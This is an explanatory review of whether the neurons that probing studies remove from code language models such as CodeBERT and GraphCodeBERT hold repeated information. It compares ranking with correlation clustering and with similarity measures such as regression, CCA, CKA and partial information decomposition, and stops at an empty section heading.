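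P is even harder to detect, because A and C determine it completely but its correlation with each is zero. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) similarly notes that a variable that is useless for prediction by itself can be useful together with others. Low pairwise correlations therefore weaken the case for repeated information but don't rule it out. A regression on the whole kept set would detect M, but detecting P requires a method that can also find products.

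### Constant neurons

Correlation is undefined for a neuron whose activation never changes, because the formula divides zero by zero. NeuroX, a toolkit from Dalvi's group for analysing neurons, replaces undefined correlations with 0. A constant neuron is then at a distance of 1 from every other neuron, so it forms its own cluster and the method keeps it as an "independent" neuron, though it carries no information about the input.

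Such neurons can be common. Singh and Sajjad found that about 23% of the feed-forward units in the first layer of OPT-6.7B, another language model, were zero on every input in their data. For the coordinates that Dalvi and colleagues study, the problem probably arises in the seven sentence tasks, where the activations come from a special token. In BERT's embedding layer, that token has the same 768 values for every sentence, which would explain why the layer scores no better than guessing on these tasks.

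The cluster counts fit this explanation. At a threshold of 0.9, clustering keeps 778 to 854 of BERT's neurons on each sentence task, but only 357 to 443 on the tagging tasks, where the embedding layer varies with the word. If 768 of the neurons kept on the sentence tasks are constant, only 10 to 86 informative ones are left. That may be why the score on sentence similarity (STS-B) falls from 89.5% to 32.5%, while part-of-speech tagging loses little accuracy. At a threshold of 0.7, also discarding the constant neurons would raise BERT's average reduction from 85% to about 90%, and the additional neurons removed would contain neither repeated information nor other knowledge.

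## What did the experiments on code models find?

Sharma and colleagues applied both probe-weight ranking and correlation clustering to the same seven models and four tasks. Comparing the two methods on one model gives some evidence about whether the neurons that ranking removes could be copies of those it keeps. This evidence is weaker for code search, where the probes hardly do better than guessing.

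### Models, data and probe settings

Five of the models (BERT, RoBERTa, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder) are encoders, which use the text on both sides of a token. CodeGPT-Java and CodeGPT-Python are decoders, which use only the text before the token. GraphCodeBERT was also trained on data-flow graphs, which record where each variable's value comes from, and UniXcoder was trained on syntax trees.

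| Task | Examples for training the probe | Test examples | Classes | Score from always giving the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token labelling | 12,000 | 2,040 | 6 | about 17%, if the classes are equally common |
| Defect detection | 19,668 | 2,732 | 2 | about 54% |
| Clone detection | 81,029 | 10,766 | 2 | depends on the share of clones |
| Code search | 18,000 | 604 | 2 | at least 50%, for the commoner label |

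Sharma and colleagues compare their probes with the oracle and don't give the guessing scores in the last column. The 17% for token labelling is inferred from the sizes of the training and test sets, which are both multiples of six. This suggests that the classes are of equal size.

Each probe is the logistic regression described earlier, trained with a learning rate of 0.001. The researchers set aside a tenth of each original training set for validation and tested the probes on the original validation set.

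The filtering described earlier cut CodeBERT's control accuracy from 77% to 15%, and GraphCodeBERT's from 78% to 16%. Guessing among six classes would give about the same accuracy, so memorised words can't explain much of the probes' accuracy on the real labels.

In the 2023 version, which used Python, Sharma and colleagues did more to prevent memorisation. They took the training tokens from web-development code and the test tokens from machine-learning code, then removed every token that occurred in both. CodeBERT's control accuracy fell to 23%, about what guessing among the four classes would give. GraphCodeBERT's was still 35%, so some memorisation may have remained.

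### Ranking and clustering on the same models

The table shows how many of the 9,984 neurons were kept for token labelling and clone detection, with the probe's score in brackets. The clone detection scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of reported clones that are real with the share of real clones that the probe finds.

| Model | Token labelling, all neurons | Kept by ranking | Kept by clustering | Clone detection, all neurons | Kept by ranking | Kept by clustering |
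|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.6% | 49 (79.3%) | 116 (83.8%) | 0.723 | 169 (0.715) | 3,121 (0.727) |
| RoBERTa | 85.9% | 229 (87.4%) | 9,984 (86.9%) | 0.815 | 469 (0.820) | 1,110 (0.802) |
| CodeBERT | 88.6% | 409 (87.0%) | 7,045 (87.8%) | 0.805 | 9 (0.799) | 2,264 (0.823) |
| GraphCodeBERT | 88.4% | 209 (88.5%) | 9,984 (88.6%) | 0.805 | 9 (0.809) | 6,124 (0.801) |
| UniXcoder | 84.0% | 29 (83.5%) | 4,430 (86.0%) | 0.828 | 69 (0.821) | 901 (0.805) |
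| CodeGPT-Java | 85.4% | 369 (82.3%) | 9,984 (86.7%) | 0.778 | 9 (0.764) | 1,679 (0.811) |
| CodeGPT-Python | 80.3% | 49 (80.1%) | 1,102 (83.1%) | 0.751 | 9 (0.721) | 1,416 (0.814) |

Token labelling and clone detection best support the headline result. On token labelling, every model scores far above 17%, and ranking removes at least 95.9% of the neurons. On clone detection, always answering "clone" would match the oracle scores only if clones made up 57% (for BERT's score) to 71% (for UniXcoder's) of the test set. Nine neurons are enough for clone detection in four of the models, though fine-tuning had already trained those models on this task.

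Ranking kept fewer neurons than clustering in all 28 combinations of model and task. The difference was largest for token labelling in GraphCodeBERT, where ranking kept 209 neurons and matched the oracle. The selection procedure for clustering removed no neurons there, and the same was true for RoBERTa and CodeGPT-Java. In the 2023 version, the procedure again selected no clustering for GraphCodeBERT when the tokens were Python.

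The 9,775 neurons removed from GraphCodeBERT are probably not all exact copies of single neurons among the 209 that were kept. If they were, clustering at the lowest threshold would have grouped every copy with its original, and keeping any one neuron from each group would have preserved the information in the 209. Clustering would then have removed at least 9,775 neurons without loss, and nothing in the selection procedure would have ruled out that result.

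This doesn't rule out approximate copies. Among the six artificial neurons, drawing the noisy copy B instead of A lowers the probe's accuracy by about two points. A procedure that allows only a small loss of accuracy could reject clustering for this reason alone. Sharma and colleagues similarly interpret the low clustering thresholds to mean that neurons with very similar activation patterns can still hold details that matter for the task.

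The comparison also can't detect when a removed neuron repeats a combination of kept ones, as M does with A and C. Cluster counts at every threshold, regardless of accuracy, would show directly how many near-copies there are. Dalvi and colleagues published those counts for BERT, but the main tables for the code models give only the selected threshold.

### How much the scores vary without any removal

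"No clustering" may also have been selected partly by luck. For CodeGPT-Java on token labelling, the tables include three scores for probes that used all 9,984 neurons. The oracle scored 85.4%, the clustering run that removed nothing scored 86.7%, and the layer-selection run that kept every layer scored 82.7%. Since the inputs were the same, the four-point spread presumably comes from retraining the probe or from unreported differences in settings. Ranking's apparent loss of 3.2 points on this model is within that spread. A procedure that compares thresholds by accuracy could easily choose a different threshold on another run.

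The 2023 version has a larger discrepancy. GraphCodeBERT's oracle labels 89.3% of Python tokens correctly, while the clustering run with no neurons removed labels 98.2% correctly. Retraining alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about nine points, so the two runs probably used different data or settings.

The text and the tables also give different results for UniXcoder. According to the text of the 2024 version, clustering on token labelling removes none of UniXcoder's neurons and over 70% of those in every other model. In the table, it removes 55.6% of UniXcoder's neurons, and only BERT and CodeGPT-Python lose more than 70%. The table is more likely to be right, because its counts and percentages match and the 2023 results for Python are similar.

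### Why some models cluster more than others

The researchers' explanations for the differences between models don't fit all the results. In 2023 they suggested that clustering removes few neurons from GraphCodeBERT because its training on data flow spreads token information over more neurons. But in the 2024 results clustering removes just as few from RoBERTa, which was pretrained without data flow or code. They also suggested that clustering removes many neurons from the Python version of CodeGPT because it was trained on only one programming language. CodeGPT-Java was also trained on only one, but clustering removes none of its neurons on Java tokens.

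The number of neurons that clustering keeps also seems to depend on the input text. At a threshold of 0.8, clustering keeps only 116 of BERT's neurons on Java tokens, whereas Dalvi and colleagues kept about 758 on English words at the same threshold. BERT's pretraining included no code, and it has the lowest accuracy of the seven models. Perhaps its neurons respond to Java in fewer distinct ways than to English, which would make them more correlated with one another.

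### What token labelling cannot test

In GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeGPT-Python, Sharma and colleagues could drop all twelve layers above the embedding layer. The embedding layer alone scored 88.5%, 94.5% and 79.5%, compared with 88.4%, 84.0% and 80.3% for all the neurons. This layer represents each token without any information from the surrounding code, but a token's class (identifier, keyword, string, modifier, type or number) is often clear from its own characters. A string usually has quotation marks, for example, and a number has digits.

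Token labelling therefore needs little or no context in these models. Whatever the upper layers compute about the rest of the program, such as where a variable gets its value, would look irrelevant to this task even if the model represented it perfectly. The results are good evidence that a few neurons are enough for token labelling, but they are a poor test of what else the removed neurons hold.

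### Defect detection and code search against guessing

The same comparison for the other two tasks includes a row for always giving the commoner label.

| Model | Defect detection, all neurons | Kept by ranking | Kept by clustering | Code search, all neurons | Kept by ranking | Kept by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Commoner label* | *about 54.4%* | | | *at least 50%* | | |
| BERT | 61.5% | 29 (61.6%) | 2,600 (63.0%) | 50.2% | 718 (49.2%) | 768 (52.5%) |
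| RoBERTa | 48.4% | 9 (57.0%) | 1,977 (57.5%) | 49.2% | 539 (50.8%) | 768 (53.3%) |
| CodeBERT | 64.0% | 79 (64.2%) | 1,742 (65.5%) | 54.1% | 569 (51.8%) | 768 (55.5%) |
| GraphCodeBERT | 63.9% | 489 (62.6%) | 2,555 (64.4%) | 46.5% | 429 (52.3%) | 1,454 (53.5%) |
| UniXcoder | 66.8% | 29 (65.3%) | 8,890 (67.0%) | 51.0% | 599 (50.3%) | 768 (52.3%) |
| CodeGPT-Java | 61.3% | 9 (58.8%) | 1,023 (62.6%) | 52.2% | 1,497 (50.3%) | 2,303 (52.2%) |
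| CodeGPT-Python | 63.6% | 79 (61.6%) | 1,023 (62.6%) | 47.7% | 1,497 (50.3%) | 1,536 (49.3%) |

The two CodeGPT models have identical clustering results on defect detection, including accuracy to two decimal places, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

The defect detection data come from Devign, a set of C functions from two open-source projects. *On using distributed representations of source code* (2021) describes the functions as labelled by security experts. *Outside the Comfort Zone* (2024) counts 12,460 vulnerable functions and 14,858 non-vulnerable ones, so always answering "not vulnerable" would be right 54.4% of the time on the whole set. Sharma and colleagues used the CodeXGLUE benchmark, for which Lu, Guo and colleagues (2021) split the functions at random. The 2,732 test functions should therefore have the same balance to within a percentage point or two.

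Six of the seven oracles beat this baseline: UniXcoder's by 12.4 points, CodeBERT's by 9.6, GraphCodeBERT's by 9.5, CodeGPT-Python's by 9.2, BERT's by 7.1 and CodeGPT-Java's by 6.9. RoBERTa's oracle is 6.0 points below the baseline, so almost any small set of its neurons would match or beat the oracle.

The probe's small lead over guessing seems to reflect the difficulty of the task more than a weakness in the probe. *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2022) fine-tuned CodeBERT on Devign with three random seeds and reported an average accuracy of 64%, the same as the probe's.

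The oracle, which uses all the neurons, scores only slightly better than guessing, so a drop of two or three points is a substantial part of its lead. For CodeGPT-Java, nine neurons score 2.5 points less than all 9,984, which is over a third of that lead. For CodeGPT-Python, the drop is about a fifth of the lead. BERT and CodeBERT show no drop with 29 and 79 neurons respectively, so the headline result is better supported for them.

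**Code search.** In *CoSQA*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021) paired search-engine queries with Python functions and had at least three people judge whether each function answers its query. They randomly split the pairs into 20,000 for training and 604 for validation. Sharma and colleagues tested their probes on the 604 validation pairs. Huang and colleagues don't state how many of these have each label, but with only two labels, always choosing the more common one scores at least 50%.

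Three of the seven oracles are below 50%. The best, CodeBERT's, scores 54.1%. With 604 examples, the standard error is about 2 points, so that score is only about two standard errors above 50%, the lowest possible baseline. If the labels are uneven, the baseline is higher and the lead is smaller. A kept set of neurons can match oracles this weak without carrying any information about the task.

The sizes of the kept sets are equally hard to interpret. Ranking removes at least 95% of the neurons in all 21 runs on the other three tasks, but in only one of the seven runs on code search. This difference may not mean that code search needs more neurons, because if the oracle is close to guessing, the number of neurons needed to match it is largely a matter of chance.

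The clustering results are another sign that something is wrong. On code search, clustering keeps exactly 768 neurons in four models, the size of one layer. All four are encoders, so these may be the constant neurons of the embedding layer, which clustering also seemed to keep on BERT's sentence tasks. Clustering keeps at least 768 neurons on all three tasks that use a special token, but as few as 116 on token labelling. Most of the neurons kept for code search may therefore be constants. A few must vary, since the four models score differently, but all four score higher than their oracles with what may be almost no information about the input.

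The labels may be part of the problem. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) reviewed 80 of CoSQA's pairs by hand and found that about 40% were reasonable matches. One query is about turning seconds into a time, but its function does the reverse. The review covered the retrieval version of the dataset, so its percentages don't apply to the 604 pairs, some of which are meant to be mismatches. The task was also hard at the time for models with no neurons removed. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT on CoSQA and got 52.9% on a separate test of 1,046 pairs, or 63.4% with an improved training method.

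### The two theses and newer models

Two theses from the same group extend the work. Hu (2024), in *Redundancy and concept analysis for code models on the token tagging task*, studies token labelling in the same seven models and again finds that over 95% of neurons are redundant, and that several combinations of neurons perform as well as the entire network. Sharma studies three software-engineering tasks and one from high-performance computing, and also finds over 95% redundancy. The theses add a task and more detail, but they don't independently confirm the paper's findings because they share its models and methods.

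All seven models date from 2018 to 2022 and are small by current standards. BERT has 110 million parameters, while the Qwen2.5-Coder model that Yin and colleagues studied in 2025 has 32 billion. Sharma and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that recording activations from several models the size of GPT-4 isn't feasible, and that generative models of different sizes have similar architectures. They accept that larger models may bring new difficulties.

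Yin and colleagues deleted units instead of probing, so their experiments don't show whether the 95% figure holds for larger models. A study that repeated the probing on larger models would need to report the number of neurons kept as well as the percentage removed. If a probe needed the same 209 neurons in a model with 100,000, the percentage removed would rise from 97.9% to 99.8%.

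## Which other similarity measures find what clustering misses?

Correlation clustering compares neurons two at a time, so it can miss a neuron that depends on several others together. Among the six artificial neurons, for example, M and P depend on A and C. Regression, canonical correlation analysis, centred kernel alignment and partial information decomposition can measure relationships among more than two neurons.

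### Regression on the whole kept set

The most direct test is to predict a removed neuron's activation from all the kept neurons at once. Linear regression gives each kept neuron a weight, adds a constant, and chooses these numbers to make the squared errors as small as possible. If $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on example $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{a}$ is the average activation, then

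$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}$$

This is the share of repeated information as defined at the start, with the predictor $f$ restricted to weighted sums. The artificial neurons have these values:

| Removed neuron | R² with A kept | R² with A and C kept | R² with A, C and their product as predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | (kept) | (kept) |
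| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If only A is kept, R² is the squared correlation, so regression adds nothing to what clustering already uses. If C is kept too, regression predicts M exactly, which shows that M is entirely repeated information. Predicting P also requires the product of A and C as an input. Adding one product is easy, but 300 kept neurons have 44,850 pairwise products, far more than the 12,000 training examples in the token-labelling task. A small neural network can learn some products without being given them all, but a low R² would still show only that this network failed to predict the neuron.

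A high R² can also be misleading. With $p$ unrelated predictors and $n$ examples, regression explains on average $p/(n-1)$ of the variance in the data used to fit it. For 300 kept neurons and the 2,040 test examples for token labelling, the expected R² is 300/2,039, or about 0.15, even if the removed neuron is pure noise. The problem is worse for code search, where ranking keeps 1,497 of CodeGPT-Java's neurons and the test set has 604 examples. With more predictors than examples, regression can usually fit any removed neuron perfectly.

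Researchers therefore need to measure R² on held-out examples, which they did not use to choose the weights. The chance result is then slightly negative, because the fitted weights add error. In the example with 300 predictors, it would be about −0.17. A penalty on large weights reduces the added error.

A very flexible predictor can make removed neurons look like repetition even when they represent information differently from the kept ones. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) considered mutual information, which measures dependence of any form, and rejected it for comparing layers. They point out that if every step of a network is reversible, any two layers share all the information in the input, however differently they represent it. Similarly, if no two inputs produce the same kept activations, those activations determine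 every removed neuron, at least in principle. A claim of repetition therefore needs a stated limit on the predictor's flexibility and evidence that the predictor works on new code.

The result also depends on whether R² is computed for one neuron or many. Kornblith and colleagues define a version for whole layers, which divides the total explained variance by the total variance. If A is kept and D has a variance of 1, this R² is 29% for the five removed artificial neurons. If C's activations were ten times larger, it would fall to 1.4%, although every neuron would carry the same information. Computing R² separately for each removed neuron avoids this problem. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), mentions a close precedent by Bau and colleagues, who used regression to match one model's full representation to a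 single neuron of another model.

Even a reliable R² measures only how much is predictable. The unpredictable part is noise in B and the property $u$ in M, but R² doesn't distinguish between them.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two whole sets of neurons. It looks for a weighted sum of the kept neurons and a weighted sum of the removed neurons that correlate as strongly as possible. If $K$ and $R$ are the tables of kept and removed activations, with one row per example and centred columns, the first canonical correlation is

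$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Kw,\ Rv)$$

The method then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until it has as many pairs as there are neurons in the smaller set. The usual score is the average of the correlations within the pairs, or of their squares.

Suppose A is the only kept neuron. The removed neurons include M and C, and $\sqrt{2}\,M - C$ equals A exactly, so the only canonical correlation is 1, even though C, D and P are all unrelated to A. A CCA score of 1 here means that the removed neurons contain everything in the kept set, which helps to show whether they could replace it. But the three explanations concern how much of the removed neurons' activity the kept set contains.

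This problem is worse in real models because the removed set is much larger than the kept set. In GraphCodeBERT, ranking kept 209 neurons for token labelling and removed 9,775, so there can be at most 209 canonical correlations. Even if all of them were 1, the removed set could still contain 9,566 independent directions that the score does not measure.

CCA also needs a lot of data. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations, such as CCA, gives the same score to every full-rank representation with at least as many neurons as examples. With 9,775 removed neurons and 2,040 tokens, every canonical correlation could be 1 even if the removed neurons' activations were random numbers. With all 12,000 training tokens, the average squared correlation for unrelated neurons would still be about 0.81 (9,775/11,999). As with regression, choosing the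 weights on some examples and calculating the correlations on others addresses this problem.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects such scores by comparing them with scores from 200 random permutations of the data. Uncorrected scores rise by chance as representations get wider, but the correction keeps the scores for unrelated representations at zero.

A common variant, singular vector CCA, first reduces each set to the directions that explain most of its variance, usually 99%. Klabunde and colleagues say this step is meant to remove noise. That assumes low-variance activity is noise, which is disputed. The step could remove a signal that accounts for less than 1% of the variance before the comparison starts.

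### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) because of CCA's problems. For the same centred tables, its linear form is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,R) = \frac{\lVert R^\top K\rVert_F^2}{\lVert K^\top K\rVert_F\,\lVert R^\top R\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances of every kept neuron with every removed neuron, apart from a constant factor, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. For one kept and one removed neuron, CKA is simply their squared correlation.

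Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image-recognition network from different random starting weights and tested whether each measure rated a layer as most similar to the corresponding layer in the other copies. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the versions of CCA. In transformers, the type of network that includes BERT, all the measures did reasonably well and the differences were small. A measure can do well on this test without detecting every piece of repeated information.

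A simple case shows how far apart the two can be. Compare a set containing only $s$ with a set containing $s$ and $10u$:

$$\mathrm{CKA}\big([s],\,[s,10u]\big) = \frac{1^2}{1 \times \sqrt{1^2 + 100^2}} \approx 0.01$$

The second set contains the first exactly, but CKA is almost zero because $u$ accounts for nearly all of the second set's variance. If the first set instead contains only $10u$, CKA is 0.99995, even though the first set has no information about $s$. Kornblith and colleagues explain both errors by showing algebraically that linear CKA resembles CCA with each direction weighted by its variance.

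CKA is also low when a removed neuron depends on many kept neurons. With A and C kept, CKA for M is 0.71, whereas regression gives 1. If a removed neuron is the sum of 100 independent, equally variable kept neurons, CKA is 0.1, but regression still gives 1.

*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites a result from Ding and colleagues, who removed low-variance directions from a network's representations and found that CKA hardly changed, even when probes became much less accurate. Dalvi and colleagues used linear CKA to find that neighbouring layers of BERT are very similar, so two layers could score close to 1 and still differ in low-variance directions that matter for some task.

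Davari and colleagues experimented on image classifiers. In one experiment, they took the last-layer activations for 10,000 images and shifted some of them in a direction that kept the classes separate. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell to nearly zero as the shift grew, although the same linear classifier could label both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's activations far enough also lowered CKA drastically.

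In another experiment, they retrained a network to change the CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy was 85.9% in the original network, 85.5% when all the layers were made as similar as possible by CKA, and 85.4% when they were made as dissimilar as possible. They also produced a table of CKA values shaped like a Christmas tree. They accept that some of these deliberate changes may not occur in many applications. They recommend using several measures and considering what kind of similarity each one captures.

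Sample size also affects CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the standard version approaches 1 for unrelated random data as the number of neurons grows relative to the number of examples. For sets of 209 and 9,775 unrelated neurons with equal variances, 2,040 examples would give a CKA of about 0.28. A debiased version corrects for this bias. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) finds that linear CKA between image models is stable with 10,000 images.

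Of these three measures, regression fits the question best because it predicts removed neurons from the kept set, which is the right direction, and can give a separate result for each one. CCA and CKA each give one number for a whole set of neurons, so they can't show how many of 9,775 removed neurons contain mostly repeated information.

### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, adds a target to the comparison. It splits the information that two sources provide about the target into parts. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. If $X_1$ is a kept neuron, $X_2$ a removed neuron and $Y$ the target, the parts satisfy three equations:

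$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}$$

$$I(Y;X_1) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 \qquad\qquad I(Y;X_2) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_2$$

Red is redundant information, which either neuron provides on its own. $\mathrm{Un}_1$ and $\mathrm{Un}_2$ are unique information, which only one of the neurons provides. Syn is synergistic information, which is available only from both neurons together.

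In the artificial example, $s$ and $u$ are each worth one bit, and A is the kept neuron:

| Target | Removed neuron | Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to the removed neuron | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | M | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $u$ | M | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $u$ | C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $s \times u$ | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Whether the information in M is redundant depends on the target. For $s$, all of it is redundant, because A already provides it. For $u$, M is useful in two ways. Half of the time, M is positive or negative and reveals $u$ by itself. The rest of the time, M is zero, which means that $u$ is the opposite of $s$, so A is also needed to determine $u$.

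When the target is $s \times u$, neither A nor C alone provides any information about it, but together they determine it completely. In the earlier example, this target is whether "is a variable name" and "is inside a loop" are both true or both false for a token. C would look useless if tested alone, and a logistic regression on A and C would also fail because it can't multiply them. Yet in a model with neither M nor P, discarding C would lose the target entirely, and later layers may well compute such products.

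### How to define redundancy

The three equations have four unknowns, so PID needs a separate definition of one part. The values in the table are the same under any definition that makes no part negative. In other cases, the choice of definition can reverse the answer.

Suppose the target is the pair $(s,u)$, which is worth two bits. A provides one of them and C provides the other. A and C are independent, so it seems natural to say that they repeat nothing. Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy is

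$$\mathrm{Red} = \sum_y p(y)\,\min\{I(Y{=}y;X_1),\ I(Y{=}y;X_2)\}$$

where $I(Y{=}y;X)$ is the information that a source provides about one particular value of the target. For each of the four values of $(s,u)$, A and C both provide one bit, so the redundancy is one bit. The formula compares only the amounts of information and ignores whether the information is the same. A simpler definition, the smaller of $I(Y;X_1)$ and $I(Y;X_2)$, also gives one bit.

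*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses Bertschinger and colleagues' definition from 2014. That definition starts from unique information, the least that one source could add to the other, given how each source relates to the target by itself. Here it gives no redundancy and one unique bit to each neuron, which is the better answer for deciding whether C repeats A.

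Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, accept that no definition of redundancy is best for every purpose, because some of the properties researchers want from one are incompatible. They suggest choosing a definition to suit the data and the problem. They describe the simpler definition as standard for normally distributed variables and as an upper bound on redundancy for other variables. Using it on removed neurons could therefore overstate how much information they repeat.

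### PID with many neurons

The number of parts grows from 4 with two sources to 18 with three and 7,828,352 with six. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables, so even the six artificial neurons are too many. Researchers instead estimate only the parts they need, decompose small subsets, or calculate a single number for the balance between redundancy and synergy.

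Treating all the kept neurons together as one source and a single removed neuron as the other would leave only four parts. But estimating the information in hundreds of continuous activations would require a lot of data or strong assumptions about their distribution.

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied PID to pairs of units in language models. The units were attention heads, which move information between tokens, or, in one model, experts, which are separate blocks that the model switches between. The researchers recorded the overall size of each unit's output at every step of a 100-token response, then estimated how much redundancy and synergy persisted in each pair from one step to the next.

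In models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, units in the middle layers had mostly synergistic interactions, while those in the early and late layers had mostly redundant ones. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the units lowered scores on a set of mathematics problems more than adding noise to randomly chosen units did. Adding noise to the redundant units lowered scores the least.

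They suggest that pruning studies may find middle layers redundant because the tests require little combining of information. This could also apply to the code models, since labelling tokens needs almost no context. But the PID results don't show this directly. An attention head is not a coordinate of a layer's output, and the size of a head's output doesn't reveal its content. The target was the later activity of the same heads, so high redundancy means that two heads share information about that activity, which may not be information about code.

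Even the definition of redundancy in this study is uncertain. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give Williams and Beer's formula, but Riedl and Rosas say the study used the simpler minimum, even though Rosas is an author of both papers.

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) applies PID to text, using three language models to estimate how much information two premises from an essay share about its claim. Premises from the same essay had 5 to 38 times as much redundancy as premises from different essays, depending on the model. This suggests that PID can detect repetition in realistic data, but the sources were sentences, not neurons.

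### Dissimilar neurons and useful neurons

Regression, CCA and CKA don't distinguish C from D any better than clustering does. When A is kept, all three give a score of 0 for C alone and for D alone.

PID does separate C from D if the target is $u$, because C provides one bit about $u$ and D provides none. If the target is $s$, neither provides any information and they look identical again. The result depends on the target, which Riedl and Rosas acknowledge the theory doesn't supply. A researcher has to choose it, just as someone testing a probe has to choose a task.

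Klabunde and colleagues describe a similar limit when comparing whole networks. If two networks give different outputs, their representations usually have to differ at some layer, but networks with the same outputs can also have different representations. Similarly, a removed neuron can add information only if the kept neurons fail to predict some of its activity, but that unpredicted activity may be useless.

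## What evidence is there that the removed neurons repeat information?

Sharma and colleagues did not run a regression to test how well the kept neurons in their code models predict the removed ones. Their comparison of ranking with clustering makes exact copies unlikely in GraphCodeBERT but does not rule out other kinds of repetition. Better evidence comes from image classifiers, where one group ran this test, and from experiments that damage a language model and measure how well it recovers.

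### Copies in wide image classifiers

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, studied the last hidden layer of image classifiers, from which each network computes its answer. They kept a random selection of the layer's neurons, which they call a chunk, set the others to zero, and measured the error without retraining. They drew 500 chunks of each size.

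| Images | Neurons in the layer | Critical chunk size | Dimensions of the data in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, odd or even | 512 | about 50 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs in 10 classes | 512 | about 100 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 1,024 | about 200 | 14 |

The critical size is the smallest at which a chunk still classifies almost every training image correctly. The last column gives an estimate of how many independent coordinates are enough to describe the data in that layer. These estimates are small, which helps explain why a chunk can replace the whole layer.

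At about the critical size, a linear regression on the chunk's activations also reconstructs the whole layer, with an R² close to 1. Chance can't explain this, since 200 unrelated predictors fitted to 10,000 images would explain only about 2% of the variance. With smaller chunks, the regression's errors for different neurons are correlated, because the chunk lacks features that several neurons share. Above the critical size, this correlation falls almost to zero, and Doimo and colleagues describe the remaining errors as independent noise.

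This is close to the definition of repeated information given at the start, since the chunk predicts nearly all of the other neurons' activity. But a single R² for the whole layer could be high even if the predictions are poor for neurons that vary little. Errors that are uncorrelated with each other may also still be useful, just as the artificial neuron C is uncorrelated with A but holds the property $u$.

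### Why a copy can still be useful

Above the critical size, a chunk of $w$ neurons has about the same test error as a complete network whose last layer has $w$ neurons. In both cases the error follows approximately

$$\text{error}(w) - \text{error}_\infty \propto w^{-1/2}$$

where $\text{error}_\infty$ is the error of 20 of the widest networks averaged together. Quadrupling the number of neurons therefore halves the remaining excess error. The same law governs repeated measurements. If $m$ neurons each hold a property plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in their average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$.

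Repeated information can make a probe more accurate. For example, the artificial neuron B is $s$ plus noise with standard deviation 0.5, and a probe that uses only B gets $s$ wrong 2.3% of the time. If the probe averages B with a second neuron of the same kind, B′, whose noise is independent of B's, it gets $s$ wrong 0.23% of the time. The error rate falls faster than the noise because only a large fluctuation can flip the sign.

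A neuron can therefore repeat a property that the kept set already holds and still improve predictions. This makes the test for other code knowledge harder to interpret. If B is kept and B′ removed, adding the part of B′ that B does not predict will help a probe, perhaps on unfamiliar code as well. The earlier definition would count this as other knowledge, even though B′ holds no property that B lacks. Adding more neurons that hold $s$ to the kept set could distinguish the two cases. B′ would help less as the average became less noisy, while C would stay just as useful for any task that depends on $u$.

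### When the copies appear

Doimo and colleagues found copies only in networks wide enough to classify every training image correctly and trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network without the penalty, the reconstruction errors stayed correlated and the square-root law failed. Training also had to continue long enough. One full CIFAR-10 network reached zero training error at about epoch 160 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and chunks of 128 and 256 of its neurons reached it over the next 20 epochs.

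The result was different on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs. The researchers widened all of ResNet50, a standard image network, giving its last layer 8,192 neurons. The widened network still misclassified about 8% of the training images, and even a chunk of 4,096 neurons was not enough to reconstruct everything relevant in the layer.

Pretrained code models probably resemble the ImageNet case more than the CIFAR one, because a model that predicts tokens in a huge collection of code can't get all of them right. Copies fine-tuned for clone or defect detection might come closer to getting every example right, since they separate only two classes and fit far fewer examples. That would be consistent with the finding that nine neurons are enough for clone detection in four models, but only a regression on those models could confirm it.

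### Random subsets of neurons

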